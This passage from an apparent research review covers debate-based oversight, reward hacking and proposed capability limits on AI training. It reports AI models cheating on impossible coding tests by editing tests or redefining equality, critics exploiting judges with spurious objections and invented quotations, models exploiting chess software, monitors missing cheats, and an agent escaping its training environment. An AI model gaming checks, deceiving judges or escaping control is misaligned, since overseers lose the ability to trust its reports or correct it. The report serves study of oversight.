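The human results are encouraging but weaker than they look. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would achieve, so some of its gain could have come from people with false beliefs becoming unsure. The two human groups finished only 9 points apart, which could be due to chance with fewer than 100 people in each. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time would also provide a poor training signal.

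Combining people's judgements improved the signal. When Carro and colleagues grouped answers and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. People who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone, but they made up little more than a quarter of the judges. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

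Debaters may also win through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or information placed to anchor the reader's judgement. They did this equally often for the right side and the wrong side. On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten arguments (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show an effect for any one technique.

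The study's design may have exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out any fallacies the rewriting introduced. In actual debate training, the opponent could respond, but the debaters would also have many more chances to discover what sways a judge.

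### When a critic helps an AI judge

Training needs far more verdicts than people can provide, so developers often use weaker AI models as judges. Results with these judges are mixed, which may be because some use the help they are given better than others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose solutions to coding or logic problems and a critic agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether each solution was correct.

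They tested five pairs of models. In three, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, with performance on correct and incorrect solutions weighted equally. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, judges checked the solutions much less often with a critic than without one.

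Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This matters because accepting a wrong solution trains the policy to produce more like it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general law. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairs, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one matters.

As with ensembles of reward models, adding more judges doesn't help with weaknesses they all share. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but didn't help panels of seven copies of one model. When three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of identical models, lone judges with the right answer changed it more often than lone judges with the wrong one.

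### Keeping pace with stronger models

A stronger model is harder to judge, but it can also be a better critic. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Saunders and colleagues (2022) that found both effects as models grew. They also describe a study by Engels and colleagues (2025), which measured how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger system in four games. For a given gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate, but the rate fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger. Better oversight methods can therefore raise the success rate, but stopping its decline would also require the overseers to improve.

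Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate could help a fixed judge as the policy improved. The judge solved about 67% of the mathematics problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it. In the debate version, the policy also played a critic, which earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

Without the critic, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without the critic. The higher peak is a small improvement, and it is less useful to developers who can't locate the peak than the fact that accuracy didn't decline afterward.

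This better proxy worked only when the critic was constrained. In early trials with no limit on length, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters trained with current models will learn to exploit the judge by default, unless developers constrain them. They contrast their results with those of a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions became more accurate but the critic still learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

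To imitate a wider gap in ability, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The policy then learned to exploit the judge faster. Letting the policy reply to the critic slowed the exploitation and brought accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved with the critique alone. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from such replies, but they did not train their debaters. An extra round can therefore make up for some weakness in the judge during training. The debates were poor, though, with critics inventing quotations and the policy responding with capital letters and accusations.

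How much a critic can help also depends on what the judge can understand. When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on the correct answers, it learned to recognize wrong solutions accurately, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. If the same is true of human judges, they could have an assistant that can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones and still reach the wrong verdict.

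### Revising the judgement during optimization

Fresh feedback works best when judges can see what has gone wrong. If a model begins to pad its answers, judges can mark the new answers down, and the next reward model can learn to penalize padding. The large gain that Gao and colleagues estimated for repeated retraining depends on these corrections.

Repeated checks can't catch errors that judges are unable to see. Suppose each check misses 20% of a model's errors. If judges miss them through carelessness, three independent checks leave only 0.8% undetected. But if judges lack the knowledge to recognize those errors, all three checks miss the same 20%. Optimization makes this worse, because each revision removes exploits that judges can detect, leaving a growing share that they can't. This may be why filtering sometimes produced subtler manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

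A new judge may not undo the effects of earlier training either. Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained on flawed rewards can learn to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, and that this habit can carry over to other tasks. Changing the form of the feedback can also backfire. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster.

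The case for revision is strongest when people can undo the damage. Developers can retrain a chatbot that flatters its users, but they may not be able to restore a user's earlier values or take back power that people have given to an AI system. Christiano worries especially about systems that seek influence and behave well because doing so earns them more of it. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy then rewards them for seeming that way. If people promptly fix every small failure, Christiano warns, they may not get a medium-sized failure as a warning before one they can't recover from.

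Continual revision therefore requires people to be slow to hand over decisions they can't reverse. If people take a month to recognize a harm and a system can make it permanent in a week, their better judgement comes too late. Delaying irreversible actions gives people time to replace immediate approval with considered judgement, but it doesn't help with errors they would still miss after a month of thought.

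## What AI developers report and the capability limits they propose

When developers train models to write code, they often use unit tests as the reward. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A persuasive explanation can't mislead a unit test the way it can mislead a human judge, but tests cover only the cases their author thought of, and a model working on a program can often open the test file and change it. Wang and colleagues note that people often assume such checks are robust against reward hacking because they don't depend on anyone's opinion.

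### How often models exploit impossible tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models do this. They altered the tests in two existing collections of programming tasks so that no correct program could pass. Sometimes they changed one expected result, so that a test required 5 where the instructions implied 4. Other times they kept the original test and added a contradictory copy, so that the same call had to return both 4 and 5. A model can pass only by violating its instructions, so its cheating rate is the share of tasks it passes.

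The tasks in one collection are to write single functions, and those in the other, SWE-bench, are to fix bugs in real software with many files. The prompt included instructions not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. Models could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed.

GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated on 76% of bug-fixing tasks whose tests had one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the bug-fixing tasks with contradictory tests, and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. The models cheated much less on single-function tasks, where GPT-5's rate with one altered result was 2.9%.

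Models cheated by editing the tests, writing special answers for the inputs being tested, counting calls so that a function could return a different result the second time, or redefining equality so that every comparison returned true. On the contradictory bug fixes, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time.

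More capable models generally cheated more on the bug fixes, which fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that reward hacking gets worse as models improve. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7, so the trend can be reversed. The cheating rate also counts only successful attempts, so some of the trend may reflect greater skill at cheating rather than a greater tendency to try.

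All the models faced the same tests, but they differed in size, training data and the rewards their developers had used, so the comparison can't show which of these raised or lowered the rate. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, exploitation sometimes appeared suddenly as networks grew. Those simulations are better evidence about capability because the rewards stayed the same.

### What happens when developers repair the test

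Zhong and colleagues also varied the conditions while keeping the model fixed, which gives a cleaner comparison. All the rates below are for tasks with contradictory tests:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | Single functions | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | Single functions | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter prompt | Bug fixes | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
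| Stricter prompt | Bug fixes | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call a person | Bug fixes | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call a person | Bug fixes | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several | Bug fixes | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored most of that performance and stopped test editing. This worked especially well for Opus 4.1, which relied on editing, but models could still return special answers for the tests or redefine comparisons. Repairing a grader this way removes a known exploit with little loss of performance but leaves other exploits available.

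Some of the largest reductions in cheating came from changes that didn't alter the tests. The loosest prompt asked models to pass all the tests, so a model that cheated might have been following one half of a contradictory request. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers removed that phrase. Giving models the option to stop reduced cheating a great deal in OpenAI's models and much less in Opus 4.1.

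Allowing extra submissions applies mild optimization pressure, since the model revises its program until the tests pass. It raised the average pass rate on solvable bug fixes from 80% to 83% and the rate of cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

Developers can also add a monitor, a language model that reads the record of each attempt. Monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on single functions but 42% to 65% on bug fixes. If they caught GPT-5's cheating at the bug-fix rates, between 19% and 31% of the contradictory bug fixes would still contain undetected cheating. Training against such a monitor would reward the cheats it misses.

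Reports from outside the laboratory describe similar behaviour. Zhong and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organization that tests the most capable models, that o3 replaced a program's clock function to fool the scoring system. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which o3 and DeepSeek-R1, told to win at chess, often exploited flaws in the software once they judged the opponent too strong to beat.

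A system can exploit a proxy even when nobody retrains the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a production system whose prompts were revised over time to earn better scores from an AI judge. The judge accepted 23.1% of explanations before one revision and 80.0% after it, because the revision adopted vocabulary the judge favoured. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change, so the apparent improvement was useless but not harmful. In a separate incident, corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules, which made the system worse.

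Individual cases like these show that an exploit is possible, but not how often it happens, because nobody publishes the ordinary attempts alongside the striking ones. Reported cases could also rise because people are looking more closely.

### Training on the test and teaching the reasons

A developer who finds bad behaviour with a test can train the model on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) examined this at Anthropic, using older Claude models and a test built from fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The test score had been a proxy for good behaviour in general, and this training made it a less reliable one.

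Other kinds of training generalised further. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

The advice data looked quite different from the test, so this result is more informative than a similar score from training on the test itself. A model can do well on familiar cases by learning their surface features, but to do well on unfamiliar ones it has to learn something that applies to both. Teaching reasons gave the developers a better proxy to train on, and the test remained useful because they kept it separate from that proxy.

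It is less clear how far the improvement extends. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a more pessimistic general assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because a method can outperform its alternatives on one test and still fail in many situations. Lindsey gives no rates, so we can't tell from the update how much of the gap the newer training closes. The separate audits are also proxies, and they would lose their value if developers began training on them.

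### Does an unknown breaking point call for a limit?

Maier and colleagues think no amount of work on training targets or tests removes the need for a capability limit. They begin by dividing the gap between a trained model and a perfect one into three errors, which come from finite networks (approximation error), finite data (estimation error) and training that stops short (optimization error). None can be negative, and in practice none is zero, so every model departs from its training objective somewhere.

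That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the departures are dangerous. Maier and colleagues go on to recommend two limits: stopping training early, which deliberately leaves some optimization error, and using a smaller network, which increases approximation error. So by their own account, a larger departure from the training objective can make a system safer.

Maier and colleagues must next show that strong optimization will turn the gap into serious harm. They rely on the theorems about tails, which show that optimization does harm if the proxy's error has a heavy enough tail compared with the true objective. They consider such an error a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy leaves many aspects of human preferences unconstrained and the error can grow along any of them.

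Having many aspects doesn't by itself make the total error heavy-tailed, because a sum of many independent, light-tailed errors is still light-tailed. The errors become more dangerous if one aspect has a heavy tail, or if a system can push many aspects in a bad direction at once. This step seems plausible but unproven, since Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions, and Kwa and colleagues found no clear heavy tails in the open reward models they tested.

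Their central claim is that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because people can't express the true objective mathematically and so can't know how the proxy's errors are distributed. But people can measure an objective without having a formula for it. They can grade a sample of answers at several levels of optimization and extrapolate. For example, Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n correctly predicted results far beyond the data they had fitted it to.

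This kind of extrapolation fails if behaviour changes suddenly or if the judges are misled, and both have happened in experiments. A weaker version of the claim is therefore more convincing, namely that people can't reliably estimate the breaking point of a system much more capable than any they have measured.

The last step concerns the size of the loss. Maier and colleagues expect a capable agent to protect itself and acquire resources because both help with almost any goal. Passing the breaking point would then produce a system that resists correction. Their conclusion about losing control depends on this expectation, which some philosophers they cite dispute.

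If the loss would be irreversible, a limit can make sense even though nobody knows where the breaking point is. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 and 100 on some scale of optimization. Stopping safely at level L is worth L, and passing the breaking point costs C. The expected value of stopping at a level L between 10 and 100 is:

[L × (100 − L) − C × (L − 10)] / 90

This is highest at L = (100 − C)/2 or L = 10, whichever is larger. The best stopping point is 50 when C = 0, 20 when C = 60, and 10, the highest level certain to be safe, once C reaches 80. Stopping at zero is never best in this example, and the Goldilocks theorem similarly guarantees that some light optimization helps with a suitable proxy.

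Now suppose better measurement shows that the breaking point is above 60. The best limit rises to 60 for every value of C, and the risk disappears. With C = 60, the expected value rises from about 11 to 60. A limit on optimization is worth more when people have better evidence about where harm begins.

Maier and colleagues don't give a number for their proposed limit or a scale for measuring it. Applying a limit across different companies requires both.

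### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a scale. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, and lower values of either mean better prediction. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

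Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods for building AI systems draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge collection of text. He published OpenAI's own measurements and proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measures. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the main passage. Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

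Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be. He also expects today's main methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable, and models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them. If he is right, the proxies for safe behaviour will get worse as capability grows, and a capability limit would give developers time to replace them.

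On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, extended the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They said AI should increase people's power over their own lives, and gave this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposed limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman recommend perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say what number that threshold should be, who would check compliance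 or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### How a limit on perplexity could fail

Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss curve and offering to work with others on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, when models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

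A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives figures from the reply. The capability index below is higher for more capable models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

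*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A pretraining limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's level would hardly have constrained OpenAI until GPT-5.3, when pretraining began to improve again. Mowshowitz still thinks perplexity is worth tracking alongside other measures.

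A limit could also change the relationship it depends on. Kaplan warns in reply that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. This is a causal Goodhart failure, like the windmills that slow the wind. Loss might predict capability well while companies are free to improve both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but much less well once a rule restricts one of them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also points out that companies could use the waiting time to discover better training methods, which would let them advance faster once the limit rose.

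In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held under a cap, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years. Ivanov says a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies. The models in the data came from developers who could still improve pretraining, and those who couldn't would presumably work harder on everything else.

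Companies might also manipulate the measurement to make their models look worse at predicting text, whereas most reward hacking makes a system's score look better than it should. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely reducing the capabilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotaging performance on a particular set of texts would be trivial, but thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives. Outside evaluators could make sabotage harder by testing models on texts they keep secret.

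Even companies that report honestly can produce figures that aren't comparable. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one quarter. One treats the word as a single token, for a loss of 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, for an average loss of 0.69. They predict the word equally well, but the second appears much closer to a limit on loss per token. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would put them at a disadvantage. Measuring loss per character would correct for this, and OpenAI employees said such adjustments are not hard. It would not correct for differences in the test texts, and oaoage reports that the slopes of the two companies' published curves can be compared but their levels cannot.

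These objections show that limiting capability doesn't avoid the problem of imperfect proxies. A capability limit needs a measure of capability to decide when development must stop, and a measure of oversight to decide when it can resume. If the capability measure misses half of what makes a system powerful, development continues past the intended point. If the oversight measure is too generous, development resumes before people are ready to oversee more capable systems.

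A proxy used for a capability limit doesn't need to be as accurate as a reward model, which has to rank the very best answers correctly because optimization selects for them. The limit's proxy only has to be roughly right near one threshold, and people can allow for its errors by setting the threshold lower. Combining measures also helps. Anthropic proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, so a company would have to mislead evaluators on all three to get around the limit.

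Others prefer to limit inputs. Stein-Perlman favours a cap on compute, which is harder to disguise. But a METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity a better guide than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same compute more efficiently. Those gains would keep raising capability under a fixed compute cap.

### A model held back by its test results

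OpenAI has already withheld a model because of test results. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more difficulty staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

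The decision required a test good enough to give the company a reason to treat this model differently from the one before it. It also required the company to be willing to stop, because otherwise the test result would have changed nothing.

How a company responds to a failed test also affects how informative the next result is. Suppose half of all candidate models are acceptable, and a test passes 90% of those and 20% of the rest. Then 82% of the models that pass are acceptable. If developers respond to failures by training on cases like those in the test, and unacceptable models start to pass 60% of the time, only 60% of the models that pass are acceptable. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that this is a realistic danger and that fresh audits are the way to detect it.

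The case can't show how much harm the decision prevented, because nobody observed GPT-6.1 Astra in public use. It also can't show how many equally flawed models passed earlier tests. To estimate that number, developers would have to record their predictions of each model's behaviour before release and compare them with its later behaviour, including for models that passed by a wide margin.

### Lost benefits and competition

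Slowing AI development would delay its benefits as well as its harms. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists medicine, science and the reduction of poverty among the gains at stake. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful systems first. He wants to slow development enough to steer it. Davidmanheim would instead start by halting all training until companies have agreed on rules, arguing that the risk is high and nobody is sure where the danger lies.

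Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead.

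OpenAI gives a similar account of its own pause. Constantin reports that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. Unlike Anthropic's delay, this pause came after a failure rather than before one. OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary so that careful companies don't fall behind. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, finds Altman's worry ironic because he heads one of the largest AI companies.

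Competition strengthens the case for a common limit and makes the choice of measure more important. A company that stops alone may delay a capability by only a few months, until a less careful competitor reaches it. But under a common limit, each company has a reason to look for capability gains that the measure doesn't count, because small differences in capability are valuable when everyone is close to the limit.

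Anthropic has also adopted a limit that doesn't require measuring how capable a model is. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Days are easy to count, but regulators would still have to define which models qualify and what counts as helping. A waiting period gives evaluators time to find problems before a model influences its successor, so its value depends on how many serious flaws they can find in that time. Even the longer wait would not reveal a flaw that appears only after three months of use.
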